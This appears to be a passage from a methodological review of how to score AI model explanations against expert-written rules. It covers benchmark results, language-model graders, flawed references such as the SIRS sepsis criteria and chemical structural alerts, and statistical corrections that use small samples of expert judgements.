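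| Model | Maps: score | Maps: error | Emotions: score | Emotions: correct | Surgery: score | Surgery: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.040 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.097 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
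| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.081 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Stronger models have appeared since, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so these figures do not show how well current models explain themselves.

The researchers also tried three more elaborate prompts, asking the model to reason step by step, to question its own reasoning, or to break the task into smaller questions. None of them improved scores consistently. In the first version, which tested older models, self-questioning raised GPT-4o's surgery score from 0.24 to 0.30 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the maps from 0.45 to 0.22.

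Models whose explanations scored higher did not make better predictions. On the maps of matter, the two Claude models had the lowest explanation scores and the smallest errors. On emotions, GPT-5 mini had the lowest explanation score and the most correct answers. Across the six models, the rank correlation between explanation score and performance was −0.43 for the maps, −0.03 for emotions and 0.09 for surgery. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but Havaldar and colleagues also correlated scores with performance across individual cases within each task, and most of those correlations were not significant.

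They calculated that 100 cases give an 86 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and took the lack of significant results as strong evidence that expert alignment and accuracy are largely independent. But the chance is only 52 per cent for a correlation of 0.2 and 17 per cent for 0.1, so they could easily have missed a modest correlation within any one task.

### Why the scores do not follow accuracy

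The researchers interpret their results to mean that reasoning like an expert is a separate quality from being right. The scoring method makes some separation inevitable, because an explanation that cites fever and a fast pulse gets the same score whether or not the patient later develops sepsis. Experts can also reason well and be wrong. The paper's first version also concluded that high-performing models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning, but that does not follow, because the score covers only what a model writes.

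The lack of a link could also mean that the criteria leave out whatever makes a prediction right. The cardiac task supports this reading, because its labels record abnormal vital signs rather than cardiac arrests. A case counts as positive if at least three of four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure) went outside set limits within two minutes. The model's input is a heart trace and some background details. Most of the ten criteria concern electrical abnormalities in the trace, or risk factors such as being male. These may be good signs of a coming arrest but poor signs of, say, low blood oxygen. A model that predicted the labels well might therefore have to reason in ways that the criteria don't cover.

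Sepsis is a useful contrast because its labels overlap with its criteria. A positive label requires a blood culture or antibiotics, signs of organ failure, and a fever, all of which are also in the list of criteria. The list also relies on clinical scores with known faults. Sepsis still shows no clear link between explanation scores and accuracy, which suggests that missing criteria are not the whole explanation. One possible reason is that T-FIX weights all criteria equally, so a claim about age counts as much as one about a blood culture. Another is that the label depends partly on events after the two hours of data the model is given.

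A simpler explanation may be that the models performed poorly. In the sepsis test, half the cases were positive, so guessing would be right about half the time. With plain prompts, the models were right 59 to 65 per cent of the time. On the maps of matter, always guessing the middle of the permitted ranges would give an error of about 0.048 if the true values were evenly spread. That is as good as GPT-5 mini and better than three of the other models. If many of the correct answers are lucky guesses, no measure of explanation quality will correlate well with accuracy.

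A direct test would be to train a simple model on the expert criteria alone and see how well it predicts the labels. Jin and colleagues suggested a similar test for FIX as future work. Accurate predictions would show that the criteria contain the necessary information and that the language models are failing to use it. Poor predictions would suggest a problem with the criteria or the labels.

### Language models in every role

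A language model drafted the criteria, language models wrote the explanations, and another language model graded the explanations. These models were all trained on much the same textbooks and articles. A high score could therefore mean that an explanation repeats what the literature usually says about sepsis, in words a similar model recognises, rather than identifying what an experienced physician would notice in this patient.

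Havaldar and colleagues have two replies. One is that specialists edited and approved every list. This protects against plainly wrong criteria, but less well against omissions, for the reasons given above.

Their other reply is that different graders give similar results. They repeated the scoring of three tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and judged the method robust. All three graders put the two Claude models last on the maps of matter. On surgery, however, GPT-5 mini ranked GPT-5.2 Pro last, the Gemini grader ranked it second and Qwen ranked it first. The evidence that the Gemini grader favors its own family is mixed. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first on both maps and emotions, where GPT-5 mini ranked it fourth, but it ranked GPT-5 mini first on surgery.

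Even perfect agreement between graders would not show that their scores are correct, because graders can share the same mistakes. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that three leading models ranked other models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), while their scores for single answers correlated at only 0.72. It attributes much of the consensus to surface features that all the graders respond to.

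Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making AI graders agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. Their panel of five models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They identified the parts of the grading instructions on which the panel disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. For news summaries, agreement within the panel rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards they had set in advance.

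Only people can remove this circularity, for example if specialists grade a sample of explanations before seeing the model's grades. T-FIX may end up with less human checking as others adopt it, because the instructions for extending it to a new field describe expert vetting of the AI-drafted criteria as optional.

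## What happens when the rules are approximate, incomplete or wrong

A list of criteria can be wrong even if experts approved it, and later evidence has contradicted many written rules that experts approved. Scoring against a mistaken rule lowers the score of an explanation that describes the model correctly and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake as the rule.

### A perfect explanation scored against a flawed rule

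Take 1,000 items, which could be atoms, amino acids or entries in patients' charts. Suppose that 100 of them truly matter and that the model uses exactly those 100. A perfect explanation lists them and nothing else. The written rule is useful but imperfect: it marks 60 per cent of the items that matter and 5 per cent of the rest. The scores follow in a few steps:

1. The rule correctly marks 0.60 × 100 = 60 items and omits the other 40.
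2. It wrongly marks 0.05 × 900 = 45 items, which brings its total to 105.
3. The perfect explanation has 60 items in common with the rule. Its precision against the rule is 60/100 = 0.60, its recall is 60/105 = 0.57, and its F1 is 2 × 60/(100 + 105) = 0.59.
4. An explanation that copies the rule lists the same 105 items, so it scores 1.0 on all three measures.
5. Against the truth, the copy has a precision of 60/105 = 0.57 and a recall of 60/100 = 0.60, so its true F1 is 0.59.

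The perfect explanation therefore gets the same F1 that the rule should get. An evaluator who trusted the rule would rate the explainer as mediocre and the copy as flawless.

The damage grows when fewer items matter. If only 20 of the 1,000 matter, a rule with the same error rates marks 12 of them correctly and 49 others wrongly. The perfect explanation keeps its precision of 0.60, but its recall falls to 12/61 = 0.20 and its F1 to 0.30. In a long protein with a few important positions, even a 5 per cent rate of false marks can produce enough of them to far outnumber the correct marks.

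### Shared errors and independent errors

A flawed rule changes the ranking of explainers mainly when their explanations contain the same errors as the rule. The table adds three imperfect explanations to the two above.

| Explanation | Items listed | Of these, truly matter | Of these, marked by the rule | True F1 | F1 against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
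| Good, independent errors | 100 | 80 | 49 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Poor, independent errors | 100 | 50 | 32.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Poor, shared errors | 100 | 50 | 95 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Copy of the rule | 105 | 60 | 105 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Errors are independent if, among the items that matter, the explanation is no more likely to list those that the rule marks, and the same holds among the items that don't matter. The good explanation then shares 0.60 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 49 items with the rule on average. In general, an explanation with a true precision of p has an expected precision against the rule of

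0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.55p

This rises with p, so better explanations still get higher scores, but every difference shrinks to 55 per cent of its real size. Independent errors therefore mostly make a ranking harder to detect. If scores vary as much from case to case as before, an evaluator would need roughly three times as many cases (1/0.55² ≈ 3.3) to detect a difference with the same confidence.

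Errors in the rule can still reverse a ranking of explanations if the explanations differ in length. Suppose one explanation lists 90 of the items that matter and nothing else, while another lists 80 that matter and 270 that don't. The longer explanation happens to include some of the items the rule wrongly marks as important, so its recall against the rule is 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the better explanation. Making all the explanations the same length prevents this.

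Errors that the explanation shares with the rule are far more harmful. The two poor explanations in the table are equally bad, with a true F1 of 0.50. In the one with shared errors, the rule marks all 50 correct items and also makes 45 of the same 50 mistakes. This explanation scores 0.93 against the rule, well above the perfect explanation. Testing more cases would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

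An explainer can contain the same errors as a rule, even if nobody intended it. A language model trained on the textbooks behind the rule may repeat their omissions. An attribution method that tends to give high scores to unusual elements will match a chemical rule that overstates their importance.

### Sepsis criteria

The rules for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show that a widely used standard can be wrong in both directions. A 1991 consensus conference defined sepsis as infection plus at least two of the four signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which cover temperature, heart rate, breathing and white-cell count. SIRS is also a criterion in *T-FIX*, and the invented hospital protocol uses three of its four signs.

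In *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2015) tested the rule on records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Of the 109,663 patients with infection and organ failure, 13,278 (12.1 per cent) had fewer than two SIRS signs. These patients were seriously ill, and the death rate among them was 27.7 per cent in the first year of the data and 9.3 per cent in the last. Among patients who met the rule, it was 36.1 per cent in the first year and 18.3 per cent in the last.

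The threshold of two signs was not special either. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the odds of death rose by about 13 per cent with each additional sign, with no jump at two. An explanation that cites only one sign can therefore still be useful, even though a strict reading of the rule implies otherwise.

SIRS also flags many people who don't have sepsis. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality*, a study of critically ill patients, cites earlier findings that nearly half of ward patients meet the criteria. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (2016), a task force of 19 specialists unanimously called using two or more SIRS criteria to identify sepsis "unhelpful". The task force redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response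 to infection. It chose to measure that dysfunction by a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems.

The task force also introduced a quick bedside test, qSOFA, which is positive when a patient shows two of three signs: fast breathing, an altered mental state and low systolic blood pressure. Only fast breathing appears in both SIRS and qSOFA, with slightly different cut-offs. The patient in the hospital example has a temperature of 38.5 °C and a heart rate of 100. An explanation that names these two readings matches SIRS perfectly, but the same explanation has nothing in common with qSOFA.

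qSOFA is not simply the corrected version, as Vincent, Martin and Levy (2016) argued in *qSOFA does not replace SIRS in the definition of sepsis*, soon after the new definition that they had helped to write. Later studies showed that qSOFA misses many patients with sepsis. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings* (Tong and Deng, 2026) combined 27 studies from low- and middle-income countries. The table applies its pooled figures to an imaginary group of 1,000 patients with suspected infection, 300 of whom have sepsis.

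| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sepsis patients found, of 300 | Other patients flagged, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | 0.86 | 0.32 | 258 | 476 |
| qSOFA | 0.51 | 0.83 | 153 | 119 |

These estimates are rough because the studies varied widely and used different standards for who had sepsis, including the 2016 definition, doctors' diagnoses and death in hospital. But *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* cites a separate meta-analysis of 26 studies that found a similar trade-off when the rules were used to predict death.

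The guidance has since moved partly back. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommends SIRS or one of three early-warning scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool. NEJM Clinician's summary notes that qSOFA is less sensitive. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) also updated the SOFA score after 30 years, with new thresholds and modern organ-support treatments.

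SIRS is a poor definition of sepsis but a reasonable first screen. An evaluator who uses it as a reference has to decide whether the model is defining sepsis or screening for it, and should record the edition of the rule.

These error rates can't go directly into the formulas above, because they are measured over patients and the formulas count items in an explanation. A rule can classify a patient correctly and still omit the sign that mattered most. It's also hard to say how wrong any of the rules are, since the task force acknowledged that no gold-standard test for sepsis exists. Kaukonen and colleagues could count missed patients only by treating every patient with infection and organ failure as a true case.

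### Structural alerts and PAINS

Chemical rules are easier to test because a laboratory can measure what a compound does. A structural alert is a piece of a molecule that experts associate with a particular harm. *Alarms about structural alerts* (Alves, Muratov and colleagues, 2016) checked two well-known alerts for drugs that block hERG, a channel in heart cells. Blocking this channel can cause fatal heart rhythm problems.

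| Alert | Compounds with the alert | Blockers | Non-blockers | Share that are blockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary amine | 5,984 | 3,436 | 2,548 | 57% |
| Aryl chloride | 1,277 | 854 | 423 | 67% |

More than two in five compounds with a tertiary amine were therefore false alarms. Alves and colleagues add that the aryl chloride alert classifies compounds no better than chance, with an average accuracy of 0.50 over blockers and non-blockers, but this figure seems to result from the method. If every compound in the test has the alert, a program that relies on it classifies them all as blockers. It is then right about every blocker and wrong about every non-blocker, which averages to 0.50. To find out whether the alert is informative, one would also need the share of blockers among compounds without it.

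Their other examples are harder to dismiss. Vanillin, the flavouring, triggers ten alerts for skin allergy in one database but did not cause it in the standard test. In a set of 20 drugs, 13 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and seven were still on the market, but all had at least one alert of some kind. The UNC Eshelman School of Pharmacy, where several of the researchers worked, cites Lipitor, a best-selling drug with five alerts.

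Alerts miss harmful compounds too. *Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs* reports a test of the alerts in Toxtree, a widely used program, on 1,174 chemicals. It classified 759 correctly, raised 134 false alarms and missed 281 chemicals that cause skin allergy. It did particularly badly on molecules with two or more rings, which accounted for 86 of the misses. The test was somewhat unfair, because Toxtree's developers had renamed the alerts "reactivity domains" and explained that they indicate how a chemical might react, not whether it causes allergy. Similarly, *Refinement of Structural Alerts for Hepatic Steatosis* tested 214 published alerts for fatty liver as predictors, although they were not designed for that. Most did not meet the paper's criteria.

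An alert can fail because its effect depends on the rest of the molecule. A nitro group on an aromatic ring usually makes a compound more toxic to rats, but Alves and colleagues found that the size of its contribution varies widely with what else is attached to the ring. Among the chlorinated versions of nitrobenzene, both the most toxic and the least toxic have a chlorine atom next to the nitro group. An explainer that gives the same group a large weight in one molecule and a small weight in another may therefore be right both times. Scoring it against a reference that marks the group wherever it occurs will penalise one of those explanations.

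The PAINS patterns, which are used to flag likely false positives in drug screening, rest on narrower evidence than their wide use suggests. *Phantom PAINS* (Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha, 2017) points out that the 480 patterns came from six assays that all used the same detection technology, and that 328 of the patterns were each derived from four or fewer compounds. In public data, 97 per cent of compounds with a PAINS pattern were infrequent hits. The paper also reports PAINS patterns in 87 approved drugs, but this is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because a drug can help patients and still interfere with a laboratory test.

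These problems matter when the labels come from experiments and the alerts serve as the reference. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Rao, Zheng and Yang, 2021) scored explainers this way, using 46 published alerts for mutations and 12 for liver damage as the "ground truth". The PAINS task in B-XAIC is unaffected because its label is whether a molecule contains a pattern.

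On the liver data, the explanations matched the alerts with an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.94. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had detected the relationship between structure and harm. But the networks put only 38 to 43 per cent of compounds in the right one of three classes. The largest class contains 39 per cent of the compounds, so always choosing it would do about as well. Networks that had learned so little about liver damage can hardly have relied on its chemical causes, even though their explanations matched the alerts.

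### Medical practices that trials overturned

Medicine has a broader count of written recommendations that failed when tested. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 medical reversals in 3,017 trials (13 per cent) from leading journals. A medical reversal is an established practice that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

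That percentage understates how often established practices failed, because 1,373 of the trials tested new ones. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24 per cent led to a reversal. Neither figure is the share of medical practice that is wrong, since researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower rate in cancer medicine, with 64 reversals and 495 trials of established practices in oncology journals from 2009 to 2018, or 13 per cent.

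National guidelines used to recommend long compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who didn't, while adverse events were about four times as common with the stockings. An evaluator who had used the guidelines as a reference would have marked down any model that predicted no benefit from the stockings.

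Some of the reversals may be wrong. One trial of breast screening from the age of 40 found a 17 per cent lower risk of death from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count it as a reversal, but the trial did not rule out a benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

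The count is also only indirectly relevant to explanations, because most of the reversals concern treatments. Only 15 involve screening tests or diagnostic instruments, which are closer to the lists of signs that evaluators use. Still, the count does show that official endorsement is weak evidence that a rule is right when nobody has tested it in a trial.

### Asthma and knee pain

When a model departs from written knowledge, either of them may be at fault. Two well-known medical cases had opposite outcomes.

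In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it because nobody could tell what similar patterns it contained.

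Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using data on 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate, readable contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. It again treated asthma as protective, but this time doctors could see asthma's contribution and correct it.

The model described the data correctly, since patients with asthma really had died less often. But hospitals could not safely use it to decide which patients to send home, because discharging those with asthma as low-risk would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk. Written medical knowledge exposed this danger only because the explanation gave the direction of asthma's effect. An attribution that reported only the size of the effect would have matched a medical list of risk factors.

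In the knee case, the written standard was at fault. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, mainly by looking for bone spurs and a narrowed joint on an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which could suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. But the scale's developers worked with white British patients decades ago.

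Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The standard grades accounted for 9 per cent of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays evidently contained signs related to pain that the grading scale leaves out. An evaluator who used the scale as the reference would have marked any explanation that pointed to those signs as wrong.

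A score for agreement with the rule would be low in both cases, so it could not have distinguished the error from the discovery. Evidence from outside the rule did. In the knee case, patients' own reports of pain depended on neither the scale nor the network, and the network predicted them better than the scale did. In the pneumonia case, the model predicted the recorded deaths well, but those deaths depended on treatment, which in turn depended on whether the patient had asthma. Good predictions of an outcome therefore support a discovery only if nobody has changed the outcome by responding to the feature.

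Accuracy alone did not settle either case. The doctors had a specific explanation for the asthma pattern, which anyone could check against records of who went to intensive care. The knee result needs a similar check, because a network that could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray would reduce the unexplained difference without finding anything painful in the knee. Comparing patients of the same race would rule that out. A full account would also name the signs the network uses, so radiologists could look for them.

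### Choosing explainers and models for their agreement

A flawed reference does more harm when developers use it to choose or train something. Suppose a developer starts with the perfect explanation from the example above and keeps any change that raises its score against the rule.

| Step | Items listed | F1 against the rule | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the perfect explanation | 100 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
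| Drop the 40 items that matter but are not in the rule | 60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Add the 45 items that the rule wrongly marks | 105 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Each step improves the score but makes the explanation worse. Dropping the 40 items discards everything the experts could have learned from the model, and adding the 45 reproduces the experts' mistakes. Choosing the best-scoring of many explainers has a similar but milder effect, because it favours those that happen to share the rule's errors.

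The better the explainer, the more an evaluator loses by treating contradictions of the rule as mistakes, because a better explainer is more often right when it contradicts the rule. The good explanation with independent errors lists 51 items that the rule does not mark, and 32 of them (63 per cent) truly matter. For the poor explanation with independent errors, the share is 30 per cent.

Agreement also becomes less informative after selection. When the good explanation and the rule both mark an item, the item matters 98 per cent of the time, because two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. When the rule agrees with the poor explanation that shares its errors, the figure is 53 per cent, lower than the 57 per cent for the rule alone, so this agreement adds no support to the rule.

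Developers can also build expert knowledge into the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) describes a heart sound classifier whose training includes assumptions about which frequencies matter physiologically. It recommends testing such models where the experts' assumptions are "incomplete or inappropriate". In the pneumonia case, a constraint that asthma never lowers the predicted risk would have made the model safer. But in the knee case, training the network to reproduce radiologists' grades would have hidden the finding, because the grades leave out the signs that the finding depended on.

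Ghidini suggests treating a mismatch between the explanation and the rule as a diagnostic sign. The researcher may have misjudged which features matter, or the model may have picked one of several correlated features that carry the same information. This is sound advice if the explanation is known to be faithful, but a bad explainer can also cause a mismatch, and investigating every mismatch takes expert time. Combining the rule with a few expert judgements helps, provided the experts also look at cases where the rule and the explanation agree.

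Leaving out explanations that disagree with written knowledge can distort that knowledge. Only one of the cardiac studies that compared explanations with published findings reported a contradiction. If researchers tend to leave out explanations that contradict the literature, the remaining ones will look like new evidence for it. New chemical alerts often begin as fragments that a statistical program has linked to toxicity. Experts then review these fragments for a plausible mechanism. If a developer first removes every fragment that does not match a known alert, the experts have nothing new to review.

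## Correcting rule-based scores with few expert judgements or none

A rule-based score can mislead because the model does not follow the rule or because the rule is wrong about the world, and no single method corrects both errors.

| Method | Error it can repair | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the scores with an expert sample | World | Rule scores for every case, expert scores for a random sample |
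| Report a range over assumed error rates | World | Plausible limits on how often the rule is wrong |
| Treat unlabelled items as unknown | World (omissions only) | A record of which items curators examined and rejected |
| Combine independent rules | World | Two or more rules with separate origins, and groups of cases that differ |
| Change the input or the model | Model | The ability to rerun or retrain the model |
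| Test the rule against outcomes | World | Outcomes recorded without reference to the rule |

### Fifty expert judgements

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 explanations and can pay experts to judge 50 of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many cheap, imperfect scores with a few trusted ones. Applied to explanations, the method has four steps:

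1. Score all 1,000 explanations by the rule. The average is 0.70.
2. Draw 50 of them at random and have experts score these on the same scale.
3. Compare the two scores on the 50. The rule gives an average of 0.72 and the experts 0.60, a difference of −0.12.
4. Add the difference to the overall average: 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

The result is slightly lower than the experts' average of 0.60 because the sample happened to be a little easy. Its rule-based score was 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the whole set.

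The correction also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 for each kind of score and 0.20 for the difference between them. The standard error is then √(0.20²/50 + 0.25²/1000), or about 0.029, compared with 0.25/√50, or about 0.035, for the expert judgements alone. Without the rule, the evaluator would need about 72 expert judgements for the same precision. The first formula treats the 50 as separate from the 1,000. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) gives a version for a sample drawn from within the larger set, which also comes to about 0.029 here. Mozer notes that the method is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976.

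The correction can help even when the rule-based scores are wrong, as long as they correlate strongly enough with the expert scores. In this example the correlation is 0.68. If it were below about 0.53, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the average of the expert scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by estimating how much weight to give the rule-based scores. Here the best weight is about 0.65, which gives a corrected score of 0.59 with a standard error of 0.026.

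The weight must be estimated from the few expert judgements, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that with a small sample this can add more error than it removes. For normally distributed scores, using the rule-based scores helps only if their correlation with the expert judgements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert judgements. That threshold is 0.14 for 50 judgements but 0.35 for ten, so with very few judgements and a loosely related rule, it is better to average the expert judgements alone.

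Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology, and others have since applied it to language models that grade answers. Nobody appears to have published a version for explanations scored against a written rule, but some studies already collect suitable data. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), for example, three researchers scored a sample of explanations to check an AI judge. A sample like that could also be used to calculate a correction.

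### When the correction fails

The explanations that experts judge have to be a random sample. If experts judge only the ones they find interesting, or the short ones, the average difference between expert and rule-based scores describes only those. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this on house prices. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the observed prices.

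A correction measured on explanations of sepsis predictions may also be wrong for new kinds of cases, such as cardiac arrest, or sepsis under a new edition of the criteria. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same data twice. If evaluators revise the rule using the 50 judgements, they need a fresh sample to correct the revised scores, because the rule will fit the old sample too well.

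Comparing two explainers requires a separate correction for each. Suppose the rule gives explainer A 0.70 and explainer B 0.65, while experts would give them 0.55 and 0.62. A single correction, averaged over both, lowers the two scores equally and leaves A ahead by 0.05, although it should trail by 0.07. Mozer shows that collecting more expert judgements does not reduce this bias. The risk is serious here because an explainer that shares the rule's mistakes gets more undeserved credit than one that doesn't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with AI judges of exam answers. In biology, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

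The experts may also be wrong. The correction moves the score towards the panel's opinion, so if the panel is too strict by 0.10, the corrected score will be too low by 0.10, and the narrow interval around it will not reflect that error.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that these methods assume an expert can assign the true label after reading the text, an assumption that fails if the text lacks the necessary information. Similarly, a written explanation doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether the model used the reasons it gives. Expert judgements can therefore correct errors about the world, but not errors in what the explanation says about the model.

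### Why experts should also review agreements

Experts who spend their limited hours only on items where the explanation and the rule disagree will miss the errors that the two share. The poor explanation with shared errors from the previous section lists 100 items, 50 of them wrongly, and the rule makes 45 of the same mistakes. The two disagree on only 15 items, and the rule is right about all 15, so reviewing just those would leave the F1 at 0.93, although its true value is 0.50. The experts would not see the 45 shared mistakes or the 40 important items that both omit.

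Medical statisticians call this practice discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect standard, says it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. It can work when supplemented with outside information. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, reviewers examined only 307 of 4,302 episodes and estimated a model's specificity at 87.5 per cent, close to the 88.9 per cent from a separate validation. But that design needs several other quantities as inputs, which evaluators of explanations rarely have.

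A better plan is to review disagreements more often than agreements, while giving every case some chance of review. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 explanations have low rule scores, averaging 0.30, and 800 have high ones, averaging 0.80. Experts would give these groups average scores of 0.50 and 0.60. Reviewing only the low scorers would raise the overall score from 0.70 to 0.74. Reviewing 25 from each group and weighting each group by its size gives a correction of 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.20 = −0.12, which lowers the overall score from 0.70 to the correct 0.58.

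*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends this to the common situation in which ordinary reviewers check a sample and an expert settles only some of their cases. In its simulations the true effect was 1.0, and methods that used the automatic scores or the ordinary reviewers' judgements without correction underestimated it by 0.41 to 0.85. A majority vote among reviewers did not help, because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Using the expert's decisions to correct the reviewers' judgements, and then using those corrected judgements to correct the automatic scores, removed nearly all the bias.

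Chew and Williams suggest that ordinary reviewers check 10 to 20 per cent of cases and that the expert settle 10 to 25 per cent of those. For 1,000 explanations, trainees would check 100 to 200 and the specialist would settle 10 to 50. Such small numbers may not be enough, because Chew and Williams worked with at least 50,000 cases. They tested the method on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, not on explanations.

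### Crowd ratings of neuron descriptions

The application closest to explanations concerns short descriptions of what single neurons in image models respond to, such as "lizard". In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well a neuron's activity correlates with the presence of the described thing across a whole collection of photographs. Having people label every photograph would cost about $600 per description. Labelling a random sample would cost less, but the sample might contain no lizards.

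One study used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which photographs would be most informative. It showed those to raters more often, while giving every photograph some chance of selection, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This was as accurate as uniform sampling at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The raters, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is a serious problem when they are looking for something rare. If 10 photographs in 1,000 show a lizard, a rater will correctly mark about 9 of them and mistakenly mark about 129 others. Even if two independent raters mark the same photograph, the chance that it shows a lizard is only 31 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a prior probability for each photograph, either a flat 1 per cent or SigLIP's estimate.

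The best of the five explainers had been trained on SigLIP's labels. It ranked first with either prior, but on one of the two networks its lead over the runner-up was 0.028 with the flat prior and 0.052 with the SigLIP prior. Scores from the model that supplied an explainer's training labels can favour that explainer, so the flat prior is safer for comparing explainers. Rule-based scores could guide expert sampling in the same way, but crowd workers cannot replace experts where the descriptions require specialist knowledge.

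### A range of scores when there are no experts

Without any expert judgements, an evaluator can still ask what the true score would be if the rule had particular error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to AI judges. For an explanation scored against a rule, it becomes:

true precision = (observed precision − f) / (h − f)

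Here h is the share of important items that the rule marks, and f is the share of unimportant items that it marks by mistake. The good explanation from the previous section listed 100 items, and the rule marked 49 of them. The table shows what that count could mean.

| | f = 0.02 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| h = 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| h = 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
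| h = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

An evaluator who can defend only these limits should report a precision of 0.56 to 0.98. The range is wide, but all of it lies above the raw score of 0.49, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from what the rule omits. The poor explanation with independent errors has a raw score of 0.325 and a range of 0.32 to 0.64. The two ranges overlap, but the good explanation scores higher in every cell because the same h and f apply to both.

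That last step fails if an explanation shares the rule's errors. The explanation that did so had an observed precision of 0.95, which the formula turns into 1.64 under the rule's actual error rates. Precision can't exceed 1, so a value of 1.64 is a sign that something is wrong. But when an explanation shares the errors to a lesser degree, its score will be too high without exceeding 1.

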